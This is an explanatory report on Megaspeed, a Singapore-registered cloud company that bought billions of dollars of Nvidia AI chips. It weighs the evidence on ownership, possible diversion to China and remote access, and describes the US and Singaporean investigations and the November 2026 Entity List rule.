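# Megaspeed and the Debate over AI Chip Exports to Southeast Asia

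## What is Megaspeed, and which US rules applied to its chips?

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-registered company that buys artificial intelligence (AI) chips from the American designer Nvidia, installs them in Southeast Asian data centers and rents out their computing power. It had almost no revenue in 2023, but by late 2025 it had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. US officials came to suspect that it was helping Chinese firms get around export controls, the rules by which a government restricts sales of sensitive goods abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces those controls, put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

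The case has become a test in the wider debate over whether buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand should face stricter US licensing for advanced chips. The answer depends partly on what Megaspeed did, and the coverage often conflates three possibilities. It would have been illegal for Megaspeed to smuggle chips into China, or to buy them if it was a Chinese company posing as a Singaporean one. Renting out the chips over a network to customers in China was mostly legal until November 2026.

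### From 7Road to Swiftdata

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming and cloud computing company 7Road, as Liang noted in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). 7Road sold it in March 2023, the year many articles give for its founding, and it took its present name. The buyer was Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. The person behind that company was Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman who also uses the name Alice Huang and who became Megaspeed's managing director. She is not related to Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia while Megaspeed was buying its chips.

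Before joining Megaspeed, Alice Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in the seller, 7Road, as The New York Times reported in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

Megaspeed's ownership changed again within eight months. A new Singapore company, Swiftdata, was founded in October 2023, and Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, became one of its directors on October 31, according to business filings Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). On November 10, Alice Huang left Megaspeed's board. Tan and a second man, Kang Kai, joined it the same day, as Cheong found in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026). Kang stayed on the board for only seven weeks, though his name still appears in the filings of Megaspeed's overseas subsidiaries. Swiftdata took over Megaspeed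 that November, and four days later Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online.

Swiftdata currently holds all 10 million Megaspeed shares, and Tan Yong Pong is the sole director of both companies, according to the Singapore registry records in Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026). The New York Times identified Tan as the owner of the shell company that owns Megaspeed, so the entire chain of legal ownership is in Singapore.

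### Who runs the company?

Nvidia accepted that chain. A spokesman told The New York Times that Nvidia's compliance staff had looked into Megaspeed and concluded that its owner was a company headquartered outside China, with "no China shareholders". C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that analyzes trade and corporate records, concluded that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. (A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls or profits from a company, regardless of whose name is on the shares.) The two accounts are in tension but don't quite contradict each other, because a person with ties to China can still run a Singaporean company.

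Accounts of Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road, also differ. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton, in *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), called it a "Chinese government-owned cloud company". The New York Times found the Chinese central government and several local governments among 7Road's owners, which is a weaker claim because a state can own part of a company. 7Road separated from Megaspeed in 2023, so its ownership is relevant to the later chip purchases only if that separation was not real.

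Doubts about whether Megaspeed is real come mostly from what reporters found when they looked for the people named in its filings. A human resources manager at its Singapore office told The New York Times that Tan Yong Pong was never there, that most of the firm's directors worked from China and that most of its clients were Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with the registry, which lists Tan Yong Pong as the only director. She may have used "directors" to mean senior staff, or people who ran the company without appearing in its filings. The newspaper placed Tan Yong Pong in Shanghai, based on business records and his social media account. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, could not establish where he was.

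The addresses are also odd, though they are weaker evidence. When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered office, the tenant was an interior design firm whose co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. But all three companies have the same company secretary, who may simply have registered several clients at one address.

Megaspeed's list of directors did not show everyone who mattered at the company. Alice Huang left the board in November 2023 but officially left the company on August 30, 2025, according to a Megaspeed statement reported in The Straits Times article *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left company in August 2025* (2026). The almost 22 months between those dates cover the period of heavy buying. Megaspeed did not answer when Liang asked what her role had been.

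### The business and its sites

Megaspeed describes itself on its website as a specialized cloud provider. It rents out time on machines it owns, including Nvidia's HGX H100 and the newer, cabinet-sized GB200 NVL72. Training a large AI model takes thousands of such chips working together for weeks or months, and many developers prefer renting them to buying them.

Megaspeed's total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nearly nothing to $294.3 million, according to Liang. Its liabilities also reached almost $3 billion, so it had funded nearly all its assets with money it owed to others. The auditors raised no objection to the company's accounts. Megaspeed lost about $20 million after tax in 2024, AsiaOne reported.

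Most of Megaspeed's activity takes place outside Singapore. Its 2024 financial statements list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, as Cheong and Liang reported in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). The important one is Speedmatrix, which Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024. Its office is above a shopping mall in Johor, the state across the border from Singapore. Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centers for its own servers and chips, the Malaysian trade ministry said in a statement that Tan Ai Leng reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). Megaspeed also has computing sites in Indonesia, an office in Jakarta and a subsidiary in Thailand.

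According to a filing, Speedmatrix pledged specified IT and network equipment in Malaysia to Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), which belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, under an agreement of June 18, 2024. The pledge gives Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. Cheong and Liang found that it was still active in November 2026. According to Thairath Online's account of the Bloomberg investigation, Alibaba is also a Megaspeed customer.

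### Why the chips need a license

BIS has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China since October 2022, partly because the chips have both commercial and military uses. Fortune (2025) quoted an indictment in a separate smuggling case, which alleged that the Chinese military wanted Nvidia chips for designing and testing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and for AI surveillance tools. The restrictions are also meant to preserve the US lead in AI, since whoever has the most computing power can train the most capable systems.

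The restriction is a license requirement. Before shipping, the exporter must determine whether the product, destination, recipient or intended use triggers it. If any of them does, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. If none does, the exporter can ship without applying, and the government depends heavily on the seller's own judgment of its customer.

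US export controls also apply after goods leave the country. A Malaysian company that sends a controlled American chip on to China is re-exporting it and needs a US license, much as an exporter in California would.

The headquarters rule requires a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips go. If the rules considered only the destination, a Chinese company could avoid them by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and taking delivery there. The headquarters rule would have covered Megaspeed if it were a subsidiary of 7Road, and The New York Times observed that its purchases would then have been illegal. As an independent Singaporean company operating in Malaysia or Indonesia, it could buy the same chips without a license.

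Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud committed on its soil, AsiaOne noted. Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required one to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country, according to Tan Ai Leng.

### One server, three situations

Suppose that in 2024 a Singapore company orders a server containing eight advanced Nvidia chips from an American manufacturer. The company's Malaysian subsidiary receives the server and installs it in a rented hall in Johor. If the buyer is what it claims to be and the server stays there, the manufacturer needs no US license and the subsidiary needs no Malaysian import permit.

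**The server goes to China.** A few months later, someone takes the machine out of its rack and ships it to Shenzhen through a third country. Moving goods through an intermediate country is called transshipment, and it is lawful unless it evades a control. This shipment does evade one, so it is also diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a place the rules do not allow without a license. To prove diversion, investigators would have to connect particular hardware to China, for example through a serial number, a freight record or a witness, and show that nobody held a license for the move. A criminal conviction would also require proof that the accused acted willfully.

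An end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said and used as the buyer said, provides only limited evidence about diversion. A missing server is suspicious, but it might be in another hall in Johor or with another Malaysian owner. A server that is present and running has not been diverted, but it could be later. C4ADS traced 50 smuggled shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It treats those shipments separately from its questions about Megaspeed, which concern the company's ownership.

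**The server stays, but the buyer is Chinese.** In this case, the server never leaves Johor, but the Singaporean shareholder is a front for a company in China that owns and directs the buyer. The headquarters rule required a license for the sale, so the violation occurred when the server was shipped, regardless of where it is now. Counting the chips in the building would not reveal this violation.

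Investigators would have to prove that the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China at the time of the sale. Company registries seldom settle that, because the purpose of a front is to have an acceptable owner registered. Better evidence would be a private agreement to hold shares for someone else, bank records showing who supplied the capital and took the profits, or messages showing who gave the orders. Having Chinese customers or managers is not enough. Nor is the Apex pledge, since a lender with a claim on a borrower's equipment is not the borrower's parent. The pledge would be stronger evidence if the same Chinese company had also put up the money, chosen the machines and used most of their capacity, because the Singaporean's ownership would then be largely nominal.

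**The server stays, and a Chinese customer rents it.** In this version the buyer really is Singaporean. An engineer in Shanghai logs in to the server over the internet and trains a model on it, so only data crosses a border. For most of Megaspeed's history, US rules largely did not restrict this kind of remote access, because they governed where chips went and who bought them. Chinese firms did not need to hide their use of it. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Jakarta that it could not have imported, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

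Proving that the customer was Chinese would therefore not have proved an offense, at least before BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. According to The New York Times, however, serving Chinese customers remotely could be unlawful if the operator was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. That depends on who controlled the buyer, which bank records and private agreements would show better than the customer list. Alibaba's presence among Megaspeed's clients is good evidence of remote access, but it does not by itself show that any chips went to China or that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

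## What did the reporting find, and how strong is the evidence?

Three news organizations have done most of the reporting on what Megaspeed bought and where it went. The New York Times started with customs records in October 2025. That December, Bloomberg compared similar records with what Nvidia had seen in Megaspeed's data centers, and a year later Reuters reviewed a set of the company's internal contract approvals. They found far more hardware than Nvidia's inspectors saw running, and they found that an Alibaba subsidiary had agreed to put billions of dollars into the business. None of them has published proof that Megaspeed sent a chip to China.

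### Two billion dollars of Nvidia hardware

The New York Times relied mainly on Malaysian import records from ImportGenius, a trade data platform. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. About half of that came in the first three months.

Most of the chips came from Aivres Systems, a California company that the corporate data platform WireScreen identifies as the US subsidiary of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. In 2023 the US accused Inspur of acquiring American technology for the Chinese military and put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive specified US-controlled goods. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its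 sales as a US company. So the Inspur connection was a reason for Nvidia to look harder at the customer, but it did not make the sales illegal, and it is not evidence of where the servers went after Malaysia. Nvidia has since said that it is completing its due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

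The evidence of smuggling was much weaker. Three unnamed people told The New York Times that a US inspection in September 2024 had found Nvidia products still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. That worried officials because some smugglers show inspectors the hardware and then ship it elsewhere. The three people also said that officials suspected onward shipment to China but had no conclusive evidence. The boxes are weak evidence on their own, since Megaspeed had just received about $1 billion of equipment in three months and could hardly have installed it all.

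Nvidia replied that its staff had visited again that week and "found no evidence of diversion". Its spokesman described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud", although the company had just bought $2 billion of hardware. Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and declined to comment further.

### Where were the Blackwells?

Bloomberg's total was more than twice as large as that of The New York Times. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's summary, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). The shipments contained 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for AI. Bloomberg covered a longer period than the Times, added a second country and used a different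 trade database, Big Trade Data, so the two totals do not directly contradict each other, though neither is an audited count.

More than half of the GPUs, or over 68,000, were Blackwells, the generation after the H100 and H200. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centers, according to inventory details that US officials received.

Recent deliveries may explain some of the difference. Citing a later Bloomberg investigation, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that at least 17,544 of the chips arrived only in November 2025, so Megaspeed may not have had time to install them. Without that batch, there are still more than 50,000 Blackwells, most of which had been in the region for over six months. Nvidia saw a few thousand, which leaves a gap of roughly 45,000 chips or more. The research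 group Epoch AI wrote that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips. That verb is fair, because a chip that inspectors did not see in a data center may still be in Malaysia.

Nvidia's account changed as the questions became more specific. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". In mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. An Nvidia official added that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but the official would not say whether the quantities in storage matched those missing.

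Bloomberg's follow-up in November 2026 made these assurances harder to rely on. Stanciuc reported that Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's staff were checking against that list, they could have found every chip on it and still missed 50,000. Nvidia could have made this error in good faith. It sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explained, and individual chips are hard to trace once they are built into servers.

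Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Those two may have known their tenant by another name, such as Speedmatrix. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

### How much power would the chips need?

Bloomberg also found a mismatch between the imports and the capacity of Megaspeed's known data centers. A data center can run only as many chips as it has electricity for, so a company that imports more than its sites can power must be keeping the rest somewhere else.

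The calculation below is illustrative. The chip count is Bloomberg's, but the figures for power and capacity are substitutes from other sources.

- **Power per chip.** An Nvidia system with eight B300 chips, a Blackwell model, is rated at 14.5 kilowatts in M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025). That is about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the machine.
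- **Power for all the imports.** At that rate, 136,000 chips would need about 246 megawatts. This is probably too high, because the older chips draw less.
- **Capacity.** Megaspeed's largest Malaysian lease covers 96 megawatts for $897 million over seven years, according to a Reuters factbox in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Three smaller Malaysian leases come to $241 million. At the same price per megawatt they would add about 26 megawatts, for a total of 122.
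- **Gap.** That is enough for about 67,000 chips. The other 69,000, or half of the imports, would have no power.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the average chip needed only 1.4 kilowatts, the same sites could run about 87,000 chips and the gap would shrink to 49,000. Counting sites in Indonesia and Thailand would shrink it further. But the 96 megawatts leased in May 2025 may not have been available that year, which would widen the gap. The calculation casts doubt on whether Megaspeed was running all the chips it had imported by late 2025, but it doesn't show where any others were.

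### Four ways to explain a gap

Storage is the most obvious explanation, and the timing supports it. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, according to Cryptopolitan. A US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin that day, though the Trump administration scrapped it. A buyer who expected to need a license would have stocked up first and looked for space later. In August 2025 Megaspeed recorded a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts in Malaysia, to be delivered during 2026, which would have been enough for roughly 55,000 more chips on the assumptions above.

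But the November 2025 imports imply a price of about $45,000 per chip. At that price, 45,000 idle chips would tie up about $2 billion in equipment that loses value as newer models come out. Storage therefore becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the chips stay in a warehouse.

The chips could also have been running at sites that outsiders didn't know about. The list of facilities that Nvidia gave Washington differed from Megaspeed's public account. Nanos, Nishball and Patel wrote in *MegaSpeed*, an entry in a ranking of cloud providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that they had been tracking a "massive buildout across Malaysia".

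Or Megaspeed may have sold some of the machines to other companies in the region, which would have been lawful if the buyers were not Chinese and the sales needed no license. The coverage reports no evidence of such sales. The remaining possibility is that the machines were diverted to China. The number of missing machines fits this explanation no better or worse than the others.

### What the $13.3 billion measures

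Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, with a combined value of about $13.3 billion. That total adds together money going out, money coming in and money moving between Megaspeed's own companies. It includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times. Many headlines wrongly treated it as the value of Megaspeed's Nvidia deals. It is not comparable to The New York Times's figure of $2 billion, which is the value of goods that arrived in Malaysia over about a year.

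The largest entries that Reuters itemized show the mix:

| Type of entry | Approximate value | What it represents |
|---|---:|---|
| Server and component orders, mainly from Aivres | $2.6 billion | Hardware that Megaspeed agreed to buy |
| Two deposits from Apex | $3.6 billion | Refundable money from a customer |
| Three other computing agreements, listed with the Apex deals | $1.9 billion | Computing capacity for customers |
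| Malaysian data center agreements | $1.9 billion | Space and power, including one proposed deal |
| Agreements between Megaspeed companies | $0.3 billion | Transfers within the group |

Only the amount in the top row is similar to the figure in The New York Times. About $0.9 billion of that amount is for Blackwell machines and parts from an order dated July 2025, after the period the newspaper covered. The remainder, about $1.7 billion, is consistent with the newspaper's finding that Aivres supplied most of a $2 billion total.

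The same machine can also appear more than once. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres for $547 million, and a separate $445 million computing agreement covers 2,248 "computing modules". These are probably the same servers, recorded first as a purchase and then as a service for a customer.

Reuters could not establish which of the transactions went through, but one of them, a July 2025 order for 249 GB300 modules at $804 million, can be checked against customs data. If each module was a cabinet of 72 chips, the order covered 17,928 chips at about $45,000 apiece. The Blackwells that reached Malaysia that November were also GB300s, and there were at least 17,544 of them at almost exactly the same price per chip. They were very likely the same hardware.

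Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. If the match is right, Aivres took an $804 million order a month after the ban began, and Megaspeed received nearly all of it. In that case, either the ban did not apply to Nvidia's partners or Nvidia failed to enforce it.

The deposits may be the most important part of the records, which list two refundable deposits from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, in March 2025. One was $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules, and the other was $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Each works out to about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than the $3.2 million Megaspeed agreed to pay for each GB300 module a few months later. If the systems were similar, Apex was putting up roughly the full price of the machines it was going to use. Megaspeed began buying heavily within weeks of the deposits.

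Megaspeed and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Alibaba has said elsewhere that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Nvidia told Reuters that its policy was to comply with export controls and that it was cooperating with congressional investigations.

### Restricted servers in China

In late November 2026, reporters began to find hardware in China, the suspected destination. Two companies at a Shanghai data center site linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director, had listed Blackwell machines as loan collateral, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026), which summarized a Bloomberg investigation. One filing gave the serial number of a GB300 cabinet.

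So far no one has traced that number to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made the cabinet and refused to say who had bought it. Megaspeed's large GB300 order went to Aivres, so this cabinet probably came from somewhere else. TechSpot said there was no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent Nvidia hardware to the site.

A few days later, The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. The article appeared in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia said it had followed the rules and would introduce stronger chip tracking.

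At eight chips per server, this would be about 3,200 chips. Many or most were H100s and H200s, whereas the gap Bloomberg found was in Blackwells, so even if all the servers had come through Megaspeed, they would account for very little of that gap. The discovery makes it much more plausible that someone in Alice Huang's circle was smuggling chips, but it does not show that the tens of thousands of unlocated chips were smuggled.

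### Smuggling, a Chinese owner or rental?

The evidence for diversion lacks a record showing that one of Megaspeed's own machines was in China. In November 2026, Megaspeed's director, Tan Yong Pong, said the company had hired a US law firm to review its compliance with export controls, Cheong reported. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) says the firm will lead a "comprehensive census" of Megaspeed's GPUs. The census might help, but a total alone would settle little, especially because Megaspeed is paying the firm. To be useful, the census would need to match serial numbers to the suppliers' invoices and explain any missing machines.

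Counting the chips cannot determine whether Megaspeed was a Chinese company when it bought them. Bloomberg's doubts began with Megaspeed's finances, since the company had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online. The Apex deposits largely explain how Megaspeed could afford the hardware. But a customer that pays the whole cost of a machine in advance looks a little like its buyer, and Apex, as an Alibaba subsidiary, could not have bought the same chips without a license. Still, large prepayments can be an ordinary way to reserve scarce capacity, and these were refundable.

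Megaspeed also used a rendering of the Shanghai project, where the Blackwell machines later turned up, in a 2024 presentation to investors. The image illustrated its claim that its largest computing cluster was in "a specific area" of an unnamed country. Megaspeed has not answered questions about the project. It may have borrowed an impressive picture, or it may have been telling investors that a Chinese site was part of its business. Shanghai Shuoyao, one of the companies that pledged a Blackwell machine there, says that it is a Megaspeed service provider and that the relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

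The evidence is strongest for the possibility that Chinese firms used Megaspeed's computing power remotely, which was mostly legal at the time. Nanos and colleagues named Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer, and the internal records contain agreements with Apex that run to March 2028. AsiaOne noted that the documents do not identify the end users or establish whether Chinese firms used the computing power remotely. But Alibaba had little reason to commit billions of dollars to computing capacity in Southeast Asia unless it or its customers intended to use that capacity.

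## What did US and Singaporean authorities do, and how did Nvidia respond?

US and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed well before the first press report in October 2025. They could demand documents and question people, while reporters had to rely on customs records and leaked contracts. Neither government had announced charges against the company by late November 2026. Singapore's police gave Alice Huang a warning and let her leave the country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blacklisted Megaspeed because it saw a risk that the company would divert chips, but it did not find that the company had done so.

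### The official chronology

Both governments published accounts in November 2026, after the case became a political scandal in Washington. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs issued a press release, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), on November 12. Four days later, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement, partly to correct what they called inaccurate information in public reporting.

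| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed for possible export control violations | US |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs service open their own investigation of Megaspeed and other companies | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed | US |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US |
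| June 24, 2025 | BIS agents carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang; Singapore's police interview her the same day and take her passport | Both |
| After the June check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | US |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police warn Alice Huang, return her passport and bar her from coming back | Singapore |

The May 2025 records request is the only one in the joint statement, but there may have been earlier ones. According to The New York Times, Commerce had been investigating since 2024, and US officials inspected a Malaysian data center that September. Megaspeed did most of its buying in the six weeks before May 15, 2025. An earlier request would have alerted Nvidia before those purchases, but one in May probably came too late to stop most of them.

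The June inspection could not have established where the chips were, because agents met Alice Huang in Singapore, while most of Megaspeed's known computing sites were in Malaysia and Indonesia. The agents could compare her answers with the company's paperwork, but they would have had to visit the sites to count servers.

The two governments describe that day a little differently. The American departments said BIS worked "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's ministry said the check was voluntary and that it had not known before then of any US interest in Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Both accounts can be true, since the police could have helped on the day. But by the ministry's account, Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for four months without knowing that the Americans were too.

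Both governments say Alice Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, 19 months after she left its board. Singapore's ministry adds that she was its chairperson and "one of the key controllers". These statements largely clarify her role, which Megaspeed would not explain, and make the registry filings a less reliable guide to who ran the business. They do not prove a breach of the headquarters rule, because she may have been acting for herself rather than for a parent company in China.

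### What Singapore was investigating

Singapore's police and customs officers were looking for false declarations in the purchase of servers. Prosecutors charged three men in a separate case with fraud by false representation the same month the Megaspeed investigation began. At a press conference about that case on March 3, 2025, home affairs minister K Shanmugam said that Singapore was acting on its own initiative and not at another country's request.

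Singapore's fraud charge depends on a false statement. If a buyer in Singapore promises an American manufacturer that it will keep a batch of servers for its own use, while planning to send them on to China, Singapore can prosecute the deception. If the buyer tells the truth and the manufacturer ships the servers anyway, both might have broken US export law, but Singapore has no fraud case. Nor does it have one against an operator that openly rents computing power to Chinese customers.

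To prove a declaration was false, the police need to know where the servers went, which is difficult to establish from Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the servers had not entered the Singapore market. The police asked the US and the destination countries for records to find out whether anyone had then sent the servers on from Malaysia.

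Singaporean officials got little from Supermicro, an American server maker, whose cooperation the ministry called "limited". They asked the US for help on July 7, 2025, and repeated the request several times from September onward, with few results. Most of Megaspeed's chips seem to have come from a different supplier, Aivres, so the Supermicro records may be more important for investigating the other companies.

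In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offense over the possible false declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and they issued her a stern warning for it, which is an alternative to prosecution and not a conviction. She left Singapore on February 26, the day she got her passport back.

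The police had held it for eight months, and the US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of her company for part of that time. Neither government mentions an American request to hold or extradite her in its account. That could mean US prosecutors did not yet have a case against her, although governments don't always disclose such requests.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since February 2025. It has charged four individuals and four companies in cases that include server fraud, but the ministry did not name them. Each offense carries up to 20 years in prison.

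Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that Singapore was still trying to find out who had used the chips Megaspeed bought, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). Asked whether the US had helped enough, he said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." The two countries are working on an arrangement that would let the US do more of its own enforcement in Singapore.

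### Nvidia's sales block

Nvidia presents its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed as voluntary. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had blocked all sales and shipments in June 2025, although Megaspeed was not on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). BIS sends these letters to tell companies that they need a license to ship to a named customer or destination.

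Nvidia may not have been legally required to block Megaspeed, but it did so about a month after Commerce investigators had asked for its sales records. By then it had good reason to think Megaspeed was under investigation. Nvidia still continued to defend Megaspeed, including in assurances to The New York Times in October 2025, four months into the block. A company can reasonably block a customer as a precaution before it has proof, but Nvidia's public assurances sounded more confident than the block suggests it was.

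If the Blackwell chips that reached Malaysia in November 2025 were the ones Megaspeed had ordered from Aivres that July, the block did not stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia's chips either.

Commerce could also have acted earlier, by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter at any point after it opened its investigation in 2024. Investigators sometimes hold back to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason mostly no longer applied after June 24, 2025, when BIS agents questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in person. The blacklisting came 17 months later. Gioino reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner.

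Lawmakers from both parties want to know what Commerce told Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered the department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not shared its national security concerns with Nvidia. If Commerce gave no warning, Nvidia can more easily claim it did not know, and Lutnick's position becomes harder to defend.

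### Why did the case leave Commerce?

On November 9, 2026, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's investigation had suddenly stopped late the previous year, after Nvidia approached the department. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had emailed the agents on the case to ask for information and had told them that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official above them, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces much of the article.

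Companies often talk to agents about investigations that affect them, but Teter alarmed these agents by invoking their boss. They declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Some officials still thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the investigation. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

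In their joint statement, the two departments said only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. They did not give a reason for the transfer, and they did not mention Kessler or Teter's email, which Stanciuc dates to August 2025. They also did not say which press reports they considered inaccurate. Their timeline is compatible with the newspaper's, because an email in August and a transfer late in the year would both come after the June inspection.

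The word "halted" can mislead because, according to The New York Times's sources, officials moved the case to protect it from any suspicion of interference, and it became a criminal inquiry. A company that wanted to end an investigation would gain little from its transfer to prosecutors, though it might benefit from the delay. The reporting supports the claim that Nvidia's contact with a political appointee disrupted the investigation, but it does not show that Nvidia asked anyone to drop the case or that Kessler did anything to weaken it.

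On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader complaint. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes passages saying that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. Commerce investigators grew so frustrated with Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had already reported former officials' accounts of chaos and micromanagement.

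According to the departments' joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, and Commerce's penalties in export control cases have grown eighteenfold since the Biden administration. These figures do not disprove the complaint that Commerce's work stalled. If frustrated agents took their cases to the FBI, the Justice Department could have brought charges even while Commerce made little progress. The penalties also cover all export control cases, not only those about chips.

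The former officials' account fits the Megaspeed case, in which the department waited until November 2026 to use its most obvious administrative power. However, most of them spoke anonymously, and they may hold grudges.

### The Entity List decision

BIS filed the rule that put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. It covers seven companies, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names:

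- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, its owner Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore).
- **Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. (PT is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, but the rule places this one in Malaysia.)
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand).

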